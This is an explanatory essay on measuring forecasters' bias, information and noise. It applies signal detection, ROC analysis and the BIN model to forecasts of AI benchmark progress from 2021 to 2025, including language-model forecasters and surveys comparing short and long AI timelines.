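Suppose the question is whether an AI milestone will arrive by its deadline, which counts as a fast outcome. The strength of the evidence follows a bell curve centred on 1 for milestones that will arrive in time, and one centred on 0 for those that won't. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap a good deal, and some milestones that will be late look more promising than others that will be on time. The forecaster's *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, which here is 1. If it were 0, the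 curves would coincide and the evidence would be useless.

Separately, each forecaster has a threshold for how much evidence they need before saying "fast", and a forecaster with a low threshold says it on weak evidence. Any threshold produces two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of fast outcomes that the forecaster called fast, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of slow outcomes that they called fast.

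Two groups could both have a sensitivity of 1 but different thresholds, 0 for the fast-leaning group and 1 for the slow-leaning group.

| | Fast-leaning group | Slow-leaning group |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 16% |
| Answers right if 80% of outcomes are fast | 77% | 57% |
| Answers right if 50% are fast | 67% | 67% |
| Answers right if 20% are fast | 57% | 77% |
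| Area under the curve | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The fast-leaning group is right 20 percentage points more often in a fast period, and the slow-leaning group is right 20 points more often in a slow one. We calculate sensitivity by converting each group's hit and false-alarm rates to positions on the standard bell curve, then subtracting the false-alarm position from the hit position. On this curve, 84% is one standard deviation above the middle, 50% is at the middle and 16% is one standard deviation below. The fast-leaning group's sensitivity is 1 − 0 and the slow-leaning group's is 0 − (−1), so both equal 1 regardless of the pace of progress.

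The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of sensitivity, even within one period. When 80% of outcomes are fast, a person who ignores the evidence and always says "fast" is right 80% of the time, more often than either group. A person with a sensitivity of 1 who uses the best possible threshold for that period, about −0.9, is right only 81% of the time.

The last row of the table comes from the *ROC curve* (short for receiver operating characteristic). We draw it by moving the threshold from very high to very low and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. Our two groups are at different points on the same curve. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen fast outcome had stronger evidence than a randomly chosen slow one. The area is 0.5 for someone who can't tell fast outcomes from slow ones and 1 for someone who always can.

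The method fails if every outcome is fast, as with the 2022 AI questions, because there are no slow outcomes from which to compute a false-alarm rate. A hit rate of 84% could then come from a sensitivity of 1 with a threshold of 0, a sensitivity of 2 with a threshold of 1, or a sensitivity of 0 with a threshold of −1.

People in tournaments give probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, but any probability can serve as the cutoff. We trace the curve by counting the hits and false alarms among forecasts above 90%, then above 80%, and so on. The area under the curve depends only on the forecasts' ranking by probability, so a uniform lean doesn't affect it. Steyvers, Wallsten and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with Bayesian Signal Detection Models*, developed a version for individual human forecasters, who often answer too few questions to give a smooth curve.

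Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, tested a statistical model on 384 Champions League matches. The model gave home wins an average chance of 49%, and home teams won 43% of the matches. It gave draws an average chance of 21%, and 25% of matches were draws. So it leaned toward home wins and against draws by similar amounts, about five and four points. But the area under the curve was 0.80 for home wins and only 0.62 for draws, which means the model was better at identifying home wins than draws, a difference that could not be inferred from the size of the leans.

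### The three parameters

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the talk, presents the BIN model. The model keeps the lean, under the name *bias*, and splits the ability to discriminate into *information*, which is how much of the relevant evidence a forecaster picks up, and *noise*, which is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

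A coin-tossing game illustrates bias, information and noise. Players state the chance that two fair tosses will both come up heads. A player who knows neither result should say 25%, for an average Brier score of 0.19. A player with information about the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, which improves the score to 0.125. A player who mistakes an unrelated coin for the first toss also says 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise and worsens the score to 0.25. A biased player who thinks the coins land heads 60% of the time always says 36% and scores 0.20.

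For real events the model replaces the coins with a hidden quantity, X, that sums up everything that bears on the outcome. The event happens if X is above zero. X follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and its mean, m, reflects how often such events happen. A forecaster doesn't see X but forms a reading of it, R, which also follows a bell curve:

mean of R = m + bias

covariance of R and X = information

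variance of R = information + noise

Bias can be positive or negative. Information runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. Noise can be any positive number, and at 1 the forecaster's reading, R, contains as much irrelevant variation as all the relevant evidence in existence. The forecaster reports the probability Φ(R / √(1 − information)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

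That last formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for both, and a well-informed but noisy forecaster who had done so would look just like a less informed one with no noise. The assumption seems reasonable for forecasters trying to minimise a proper score, since they have good reason to remove any error they know about.

Satopää and colleagues recoded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. A positive bias therefore always means a lean toward expecting change. They kept only yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and mostly analysed the forecasts that stood 30 days before the answer was known. Each comparison between two groups used 87 to 191 questions.

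The researchers checked the method on simulated forecasters whose parameters they had set, and with 100 questions its typical error was usually below 0.05. They also ran a small experiment in which people predicted how computer programs would play a repeated game. Some players saw extra rounds, some saw rounds with random errors, and some saw rounds with errors that all ran in one direction. The model correctly attributed the differences to information, noise and bias respectively.

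### How the advantage divides

The widest comparison is between superforecasters and untrained people who worked alone, on 140 questions. The superforecasters' expected Brier score, as estimated by the model, is 47% lower (better) than the untrained group's.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 32% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 17% |
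| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 50% |

The share of the improvement credited to each parameter depends on the order in which the parameters are changed, because they interact. Suppose a forecaster has no information and so much noise that they always say 0% or 100% at random. Giving this person perfect information does not improve their score while the noise remains, but removing the noise first and then adding the information improves it in two equal steps. Satopää and colleagues therefore averaged over all six possible orders, a solution from game theory known as the Shapley value.

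Untrained forecasters expected too much change, and about a third of the superforecasters' advantage came from avoiding that error. A lean toward more or less change can't explain the other two thirds. This is about as direct evidence as the literature offers on whether a group won because of its lean.

The share for bias is also the least certain of the three. The model gives a 90% probability that the superforecasters were less biased than untrained individuals, but almost 100% that they had more information and less noise. Trained members of ordinary teams are a fairer comparison, because superforecasters also worked in teams. Against them, the probability that superforecasters were less biased drops to 73%, but the shares barely change, at 30% for bias, 19% for information and 51% for noise.

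Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their advantage more to suppressing random error than to reading the news with unusual insight: "Discipline may matter more than creativity here." That holds for the Brier score, but the model counts overconfidence as noise, so part of the share attributed to noise reflects calibration. The ability to tell events apart depends on how closely R follows X. The square of their correlation is information² / (information + noise), which is 0.08 for the untrained group and 0.41 for the superforecasters. Raising only the untrained group's information to the superforecasters' level would bring it to 0.22, and cutting only its noise to their level would bring it to 0.17. On this measure information matters slightly more, which fits the earlier finding of higher resolution.

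The model also fits the data imperfectly. Its estimates imply Brier scores of about 0.25 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, whereas the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. The implied gap between the groups is about right, but both implied scores are worse than the actual ones. Some of what the model measures as information may also be diligence. The analysis used people's old forecasts until they updated them, so those who revised often had forecasts based on newer evidence.

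The superforecasters' small bias is weak evidence of how they would do on AI. The model measures bias relative to how often change occurred in the project's questions, which was about 20% of the time, and it implies that superforecasters gave change an average probability of 21%. They had matched the pace of events in world politics over a few months, but this gave them no information about the pace of AI research over three years. On the four AI questions in 2022, they gave an average probability of under 10% to results that all occurred. The project had also selected them by their scores in a setting where expecting little change usually improved scores.

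The superforecasters' bias varied even within the tournament. About ten days before questions closed, they became more biased than ordinary teams because too many of their forecasts had dropped to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to win the contest, which can reward forecasts bolder than a person's beliefs, as the World Cup contests at York did. A bias caused by a contest's incentives would look the same in the data as one caused by a forecaster's view of the world.

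### Language models that lean toward yes

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), including Satopää and Tetlock, applied the BIN model to AI forecasters in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five versions of an open language model, GPT-OSS-120B, on about 7,000 questions drawn from news events, using a different proper scoring rule for each version. They then tested all five and the original model on 965 new questions, of which 28.5% resolved yes.

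Every version improved, and lower bias accounted for most of the estimated net improvement in each, between 58% and 78%. The version trained on the Brier score, for example, cut its own Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165, while the area under its ROC curve rose only from 0.725 to 0.751. Training had mostly led the models to give lower probabilities across the board. Someone who looked only at the Brier scores might have thought that the models had become much better at predicting which events would happen.

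The decomposition also revealed differences that other measures did not show. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for two of the scoring rules, the resulting forecasters had the same average area under the curve, 0.74. According to the BIN model, those trained on the Brier score had more information and more noise than those trained on a logarithmic score. The extra information and noise presumably cancel out in the area under the curve, which depends only on the order of the forecasts. The difference could matter in practice because averaging several forecasts removes noise but can't add information that none of them had.

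A much simpler measure of a lean is the *mean signed error*, which is the average forecast probability minus the share of events that happened. It is positive when a forecaster's probabilities are too high on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models about 568 Metaculus questions that already had answers. The mean signed error was +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini.

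The square of this number is Yates's calibration in the large, which measures how much the lean added to each model's Brier score. It added about 0.020 to Gemini's score of 0.182 and 0.005 to Claude's score of 0.161. The lean was a small part of either model's total error, but it explains roughly 70% of the gap between their scores.

Spiro also found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and concluded that consulting all three is little better than consulting one. A shared lean can't produce that figure, because correlation doesn't depend on the average error. But part of the correlation arises because every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. For example, if one forecaster answers 30% to every question and another answers 40%, their errors are perfectly correlated.

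Mean signed error is easy to compute, but it reflects noise as well as bias when most outcomes fall on one side. In the BIN model, the average forecast is Φ((m + bias) / √(1 + noise)). For the untrained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, this is 37%, although change occurred only 20% of the time. If we set their bias to zero and keep the noise the same, the average forecast is still 28%. Noise scatters forecasts in both directions, but a forecast of 20% has more room to rise than to fall. Almost half of the forecasters' apparent lean toward change could therefore come from noise.

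The other weakness of mean signed error is that it depends on which events happen. In the earlier hypothetical contest, Group F gave all ten events a 70% chance, so its mean signed error is +0.20 if five happen and −0.10 if eight do. The difference between two groups' errors on the same questions doesn't depend on the outcomes, because they cancel. Group F's average forecast is 0.40 higher than Group S's whatever happens. We can therefore tell which group leans more toward fast progress, and by how much, before the questions resolve.

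### What an AI panel would need

Measuring discrimination requires known outcomes, and the BIN model, like the other methods, needs both fast and slow ones. Organisers can make both more likely by asking about several levels of the same quantity, including some it will probably pass and some it probably won't. But the answers for ten cutoffs on one benchmark mostly depend on the same result, so they provide far less information than ten separate questions.

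A panel also needs many questions per person. Suppose someone with the fast-leaning group's hit and false-alarm rates answers 38 yes-or-no questions, 30 of which resolve in favor of fast progress. Their true sensitivity is 1, but the estimate of it will have a standard error of about 0.5. With 190 questions in the same proportion, the standard error falls to 0.23. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slow outcomes because there are so few of them, so in a period of rapid progress those questions are the most valuable for judging who has skill.

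Pooling everyone's answers into one large set doesn't fully solve this. People have different thresholds, so a high probability may reflect either strong evidence or a forecaster who gives high probabilities readily, and the group appears less sensitive than its members are. It is better to measure each person separately and then average the results. People also tend to skip questions, so some forecasters answer harder questions than others. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* describes methods, similar to those used to mark exams, that adjust for this difference.

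The coding of the questions matters just as much. "Will an AI system pass this test by 2027?" and "Will human experts still beat AI at this task in 2027?" point in opposite directions, so someone who leans toward fast progress gives a high probability to the first and a low one to the second. If an analyst codes "yes" the same way in both, the lean cancels out in the mean signed error, and the BIN model would count it as noise. A lean of 0.5 that changes sign on half of the questions gives an estimated bias of zero and adds 0.25 to the noise, so a forecaster with a strong and consistent view would look erratic.

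In questions about AI, it isn't always obvious which answer is the fast one. The Good Judgment Project could define "yes" as a change from the status quo because governments and borders usually stay as they are. But if a benchmark score that has risen by ten points every six months stops rising, the score stays the same while the trend breaks, so it is unclear which outcome is the status quo. Analysts would have to decide before seeing the results whether "fast" means faster than today's level, the recent trend or the typical forecast. Some questions, such as whether a legislature will pass a particular AI law, may have no fast answer and belong in a separate analysis.

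Most reports on AI forecasting compare group medians, which hides much of what superforecasters are good at. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals came from lower noise, and taking the median of a large group gives any forecasters much the same benefit. The remaining differences between medians are mainly in bias and information. If both groups have read the same papers and know of the same results, most of the remaining difference will be bias.

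The BIN model also treats questions as independent of one another once the groups' parameters are known. That was a fair approximation for the tournaments, whose questions ranged from bond yields to Ebola to Arctic sea ice. Satopää and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.12 between people's forecasts on one question and their forecasts on another. They warn that the method needs adapting where events share an underlying process, as in macroeconomic forecasts. Questions about AI benchmarks also share one, because they all depend on the same few laboratories and the same supply of computing power.

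## Errors that everyone shared in AI forecasts from 2021 to 2023

On June 30, 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model that solved half of the problems in the MATH test. Professional forecasters had not expected such a score until 2025, and the researcher who was paying them thought even 2025 sounded early. They all expected slower progress, and their errors were much larger than the differences between their predictions. When groups share an error that large, a group's rank is a poor guide to its skill.

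### A contest on four tests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four tests by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the tests were MATH and MMLU, which the Forecasting Research Institute also used in its 2022 tournament. The others were the video recognition test Something Something v2 and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool.

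Contestants gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. A negative error in the table means contestants expected too little progress.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Error in points | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 | No |
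| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 | Yes |

Intervals of this kind should miss one time in ten, but these missed two times in four. When the contest began, the record on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so Minerva's result was about three years ahead of their forecast.

Other people had expected even less. Steinhardt hadn't written down his own number, but he had called the forecast of 52% by 2025 a big surprise, and he believed most researchers in his field expected slower progress than he did. He also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a one in four chance that it would be higher than Minerva's 2022 score.

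Steinhardt considered whether the contest's design had caused the errors. The average payout was only about $80 per test, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Samotsvety was well paid and had no such limit, and it still expected too little progress.

The size of the miss on MATH was also partly due to timing. The record was about 7% until Google released Minerva on the day of the deadline. If Google had released it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and the forecasters would have seemed to expect too much progress in mathematics.

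### After the first miss

Most forecasters then raised their expectations. Hypermind's median forecast of the June 2023 score on the MATH benchmark rose from 21% in the original contest to 64.1% in July 2022. One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for 2023 after an hour's discussion with his research group, and *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains how they reached a figure for MATH. Continuing the recent trend in a straight line would have given 85%. Progress on other tests had usually slowed after a large jump, so the group assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. Adding up the likely improvements to Minerva gave the same figure. Steinhardt noted that he had underestimated progress before and should perhaps aim higher,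 and he raised his median to 73% because the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus was at 74%.

| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Record in June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind's median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Steinhardt's range | 55–90% (80% interval) | 77–89% (50% interval) |
| Metaculus's median | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

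The correction worked on MATH, where Steinhardt and Metaculus overshot slightly. Every median forecast for MMLU was still too low, though by very different amounts. Hypermind's forecasters expected a gain of 5 points in a year, although the record had risen by 7.5 points in three months the previous winter. The actual gain was 19 points, again far outside the range they thought likely. They had responded to their error on MATH much more than to their error on MMLU.

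The correction also made the forecasts less independent. Steinhardt adjusted toward Metaculus, and some participants in the 2022 tournament read Steinhardt. Sharing information usually makes each person more accurate, but several groups with similar forecasts may then represent little more than one opinion.

### Shared error and distance from the average

A group's error has two parts. The first is the *shared error*, which is the average forecast of all the groups minus the outcome and is the same for every group. The second is the group's own forecast minus that average. The table shows both parts of the 2023 errors of Hypermind and Steinhardt, in percentage points.

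| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two forecasts | 68.55 | 77.25 |
| Outcome | 69.60 | 86.40 |
| Shared error | −1.05 | −9.15 |
| Hypermind's distance from the average | −4.45 | −4.75 |
| Steinhardt's distance from the average | +4.45 | +4.75 |
| Hypermind's total error | −5.50 | −13.90 |
| Steinhardt's total error | +3.40 | −4.40 |

Steinhardt came first on both tests. We could not have learned that from the shared error, because it was the same for both forecasters. We also can't judge how accurate he was from his rank. If the MMLU record had reached 100%, he would have missed by 18 points and still come first.

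The distances hardly changed between the tests. Steinhardt was 8.9 points above Hypermind on MATH and 9.5 points above on MMLU, much like the nearly uniform gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. But if we square the errors, as most scoring rules do, his lead on MMLU was nine times as large as on MATH. For two forecasters at equal distances on either side of the average, the gap between their squared errors is

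4 × shared error × distance from the average

ignoring the signs. So when everyone misses badly, a small difference in outlook turns into a large difference in score.

The one-day difference in 2022 shows how easily such a ranking can reverse. Suppose a researcher had predicted 10% on MATH, 2.7 points below Hypermind's 12.7%. With Minerva included, the outcome is 50.3%, and Hypermind ranks first with an error of 37.6 points to the researcher's 40.3, though its forecast was almost useless. Without Minerva, the outcome is 6.9%, and the researcher ranks first with an error of 3.1 points to Hypermind's 5.8.

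### Errors in opposite directions

Four tests are too few to show whether forecasters underestimate AI progress in general. A larger tournament on Metaculus provides better evidence. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned the questions in 2019, and one of its researchers analysed the results in 2023, when 69 of the 111 had clear answers.

The analyst looked up where each outcome fell in the crowd's probability distribution. An outcome at the 90th percentile means the crowd gave only a 10% chance to anything higher. On some questions a lower number meant faster progress, so the analyst reversed the percentiles for those. If forecasters don't lean toward fast or slow progress, the outcomes should be spread evenly from the 0th percentile to the 100th. Across all 69 questions, the spread was close enough to even that a statistical test showed no sign of bias.

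The picture changed when the analyst separated the questions by type:

| Type of question | Example | What the crowd expected |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a language or image test | Too little progress |
| Computing power | Performance of a graphics chip per dollar | Too much progress |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too much progress |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too much, but consistent with no bias |

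So the even spread came from errors that cancelled out. The difference between benchmarks and the other types of question was too large to attribute to chance, though this is less certain for the economic questions. When the crowd expected too much, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th.

One reading is that AI was improving quickly on well-defined tests while its effects in the world lagged behind, but Open Philanthropy's analyst saw problems with that. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and several of the top machines had no graphics chips. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field, so a crowd that got that number wrong hasn't necessarily overestimated AI. Most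 of the questions also closed before or very soon after ChatGPT came out.

These questions are still much better for separating skill from a lean toward fast progress than a set on which AI always beat expectations. Someone who expected more of everything would have scored better on the benchmarks but worse on computing power and publications. To do well on all of these, a forecaster would have had to know which quantities would grow quickly. The published analysis covers only Metaculus's combined forecast, so we can't tell from it whether any person or group did.

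Accuracy was also unrelated to the number of people forecasting each question, which ranged from 25 to 100. The analyst suggests that 25 is already past the point where extra people help much, which makes sense if forecasters share most of the remaining error.

Earlier studies of Metaculus did not find a tendency to underestimate AI. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. Forecasts on 34 settled questions from a separate series in 2019 and 2020, which drew top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, showed no bias. The idea that everyone underestimates AI comes largely from benchmarks and from the years after 2021.

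### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay, and 352 replied. In 2022, she asked a new sample of about 740 the same questions in the same words. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander scored both surveys by comparing each milestone's median predicted date with what had happened.

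Alexander judged the 2016 survey "just right." By his count, the researchers surveyed had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. They had expected AI to be able to write the history essay in 2023, the year in which Alexander judged that it could. The only result outside their 90% range was for the video game Angry Birds, at which AI still could not beat the best human players.

As on Metaculus, that balance came from errors in opposite directions. AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in language and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

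The forecasts in the 2022 survey were far less accurate. By the time Alexander scored them, nine milestones had happened, all sooner than the median researcher expected. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. They had expected five milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT met those five about three months after the survey closed. They also gave future dates for things that AI had already done, including 2027 for playing poker well enough to win the World Series, which Alexander counts as achieved in 2019.

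Alexander suspects that the 2016 researchers were partly lucky. Many people who say a task will take six years may only mean that it is hard but feasible, in which case they would give the same answer in 2016 and in 2022. If AI does the task in 2023, the 2016 answer looks much better than the 2022 one, though the same habit produced both. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if researchers had always named the same number of years.

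Other answers in 2016 also suggest that the researchers had no settled view. Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. The median was 2138 when she asked when machines could do the same for every occupation.

Alexander's tables can be used to check how well the researchers judged which milestones would come sooner, separately from how well they judged the general pace. When the nine milestones he counts as reached in the 2022 scoring are compared with the other 23, counting ties as half, the area under the ROC curve is 0.68 for the dates given in 2016 and 0.67 for those given in 2022. Guessing would score 0.5.

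The 2022 researchers sorted the milestones about as well as the 2016 researchers did, and nearly all of the difference in how accurate they seemed came from the pace of AI progress in the intervening years. With only nine successes, each figure has a standard error of about 0.11, so both are compatible with guessing. Alexander's own calculation for 2022 gave a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks that researchers expected AI to master soonest and the ones it did.

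### From "less wrong" to "more skilled"

By 2023 Steinhardt had concluded that the AI experts in the 2022 tournament were doing better than its superforecasters, and that both groups expected too little progress. The other results from these years make it hard to accept as a general rule that experts are better at forecasting AI.

In the 2021 contest, Hypermind's forecasters expected more progress than Steinhardt did and outperformed him, and he believed that most of his colleagues would have done even worse than he did. A year later he beat the forecasters on the same platform. He suggested that experts who agree to register a forecast may be more likely to be right, and that people think harder about a formal forecast with a reward than about a casual remark. If so, the experts' lead partly reflects who volunteered and how much effort they made.

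The researchers who answered Grace's survey in the summer of 2022 were also experts, with papers at leading conferences. They still made the shared error, predicting dates that were too late for all nine milestones. Nobody asked superforecasters to date the same milestones, so we can't tell which group would have ranked higher.

Some of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters may have come from the experts reading the news sooner. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would pass 55% by 2024, though at about the time they were answering, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3%. Steinhardt thought the experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time. Following a field closely gives forecasters this kind of advantage only until others read the same announcement.

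The best evidence for expertise in this period is a calculation about MMLU. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record, at 67.5%. Steinhardt noticed that Google's Minerva scored 75% on the science and mathematics subjects, compared with Chinchilla's 55%, and that these were 19 of the test's 57 subjects. A system with the strengths of both would therefore score about 74% without any new idea. Hypermind's forecasters expected a record of 72.5% a year later, which was less than existing methods could already deliver. By October 2022 another Google model had passed 75%.

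A forecaster who was merely optimistic would not have known that. However, the calculation applies only to MMLU, and Steinhardt's forecast was above Hypermind's by almost as much on MATH. Two scores are too few to tell whether special knowledge raised his forecast on one test and a general expectation of fast progress raised it on the other. His reasoning does show that Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was careless, and that a person with the right background could see this in advance.

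### A million forecasts

Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, and four colleagues studied shared errors on a far larger scale in a paper published in the journal PNAS in October 2026. They compared 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold) with what happened. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subject areas.

Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* that the crowds were very well calibrated overall. The preprint *The knowability of the future* reports that calibration appears early, while information is still scarce.

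NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because people got better at discrimination, which means distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. A well-calibrated crowd can therefore still have a lot to learn about a particular case.

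The same analysis found that the crowds consistently gave probabilities that were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections. Averaging very large numbers of opinions did not remove these errors, just as it would not remove a shared lean.

The result for technology is the opposite of what many people concluded from MATH and MMLU, but the two findings don't contradict each other, because technology is a much wider category than AI test scores. A forecaster who reacted to the surprises of 2022 by raising every probability about technology would, on average, have made an existing error worse. Similarly, in the Metaculus tournament, the correction that the benchmark forecasts needed would have made the forecasts about computing power and publications less accurate.

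Good overall calibration is also weak evidence of accuracy on any one subject. Hypermind's forecasters were off by 38 points on MATH in 2022, yet Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports an average calibration error of less than one point over the platform's 1,141 settled markets since 2014. Both can easily be true when AI forecasts are a small share of the total. If 1,000 forecasts in a set of a million are about AI tests, and each is 40 points too low, they move the average error of the whole set by only 0.04 of a point.

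## Short and long timelines scored on the same questions in the 2025 AI survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict where AI would stand a year later. It also asked when they expected machines to outdo human workers at every cognitive task. Because the same people answered both questions, we can check whether those who expected such machines soon were better at forecasting the year ahead.

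### Who answered

The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) count 421 respondents in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. AI Digest found most of them through posts on X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less.

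Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every cognitive task by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. These views are unusual even among specialists. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put a similar milestone at 2050, which would be in the latest tenth of this group's forecasts.

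### Misses on both sides

Five questions were about the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025. Another was about the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Public concern means the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

| Question | What it covers | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
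|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning engineering (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | Three AI companies combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
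| Public concern | Americans naming technology | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was too high on SWE-Bench Verified and public concern, too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

As in Open Philanthropy's tournament on Metaculus, misses in both directions take the reward out of a lean. Suppose someone copies the median forecasts but adds the same amount, s, to each. The average squared error changes by

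s² + 2s × (average forecast − average outcome)

If the median is 20 points too low on average, adding 10 points to it lowers the average squared error by 300. If the median's errors average zero, adding or subtracting 10 points raises the average squared error by 100.

The errors in 2025 only partly cancelled out. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was 6.6 points too low on average. Adding ten points to all four forecasts would have reduced the typical miss only slightly, from 10.1 points to 9.8, while subtracting ten would have raised it to 16.6. So on these four benchmarks, a moderate lean toward fast progress barely improved accuracy, while a lean toward slow progress made it much worse.

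Some of the errors came from the starting levels the organisers supplied. They told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue baseline of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the baseline, and the same multiple of the true total would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure could therefore explain roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year.

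The outcomes are also somewhat uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher, in which case the forecast of 1.1 was too low.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three happened, and OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the weapons question because OpenAI had changed how it measured that risk, but the question ended up counting as a yes. Counting it nearly doubles the Brier score of the median forecasts, from 0.14 to 0.26, where a higher score is worse.

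### The comparison by timeline

Epoch AI divided the respondents by when they expected machines to outdo humans. Those who said 2030 or earlier tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who gave a later date. If the shorter timelines had reflected better judgment about AI, this group's benchmark forecasts should have been more accurate.

| Expected date | Average score | Median score |
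|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

Higher scores are better, and individual scores on the survey's leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. Both groups' averages are close to zero and differ by 0.073, which is small compared with that range. The medians are higher than the averages because a few very bad scores pull the averages down.

The group with longer timelines scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time.

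The groups may still have differed in accuracy. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085 for the gap, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of 0.09 for people with short timelines to a lead of 0.24 for people with longer ones. If each group had about 200 members, a lead of 0.24 is more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The survey rules out a large advantage for either side but not a modest one. For comparison, the most and least accurate groups of participants in the 2022 tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

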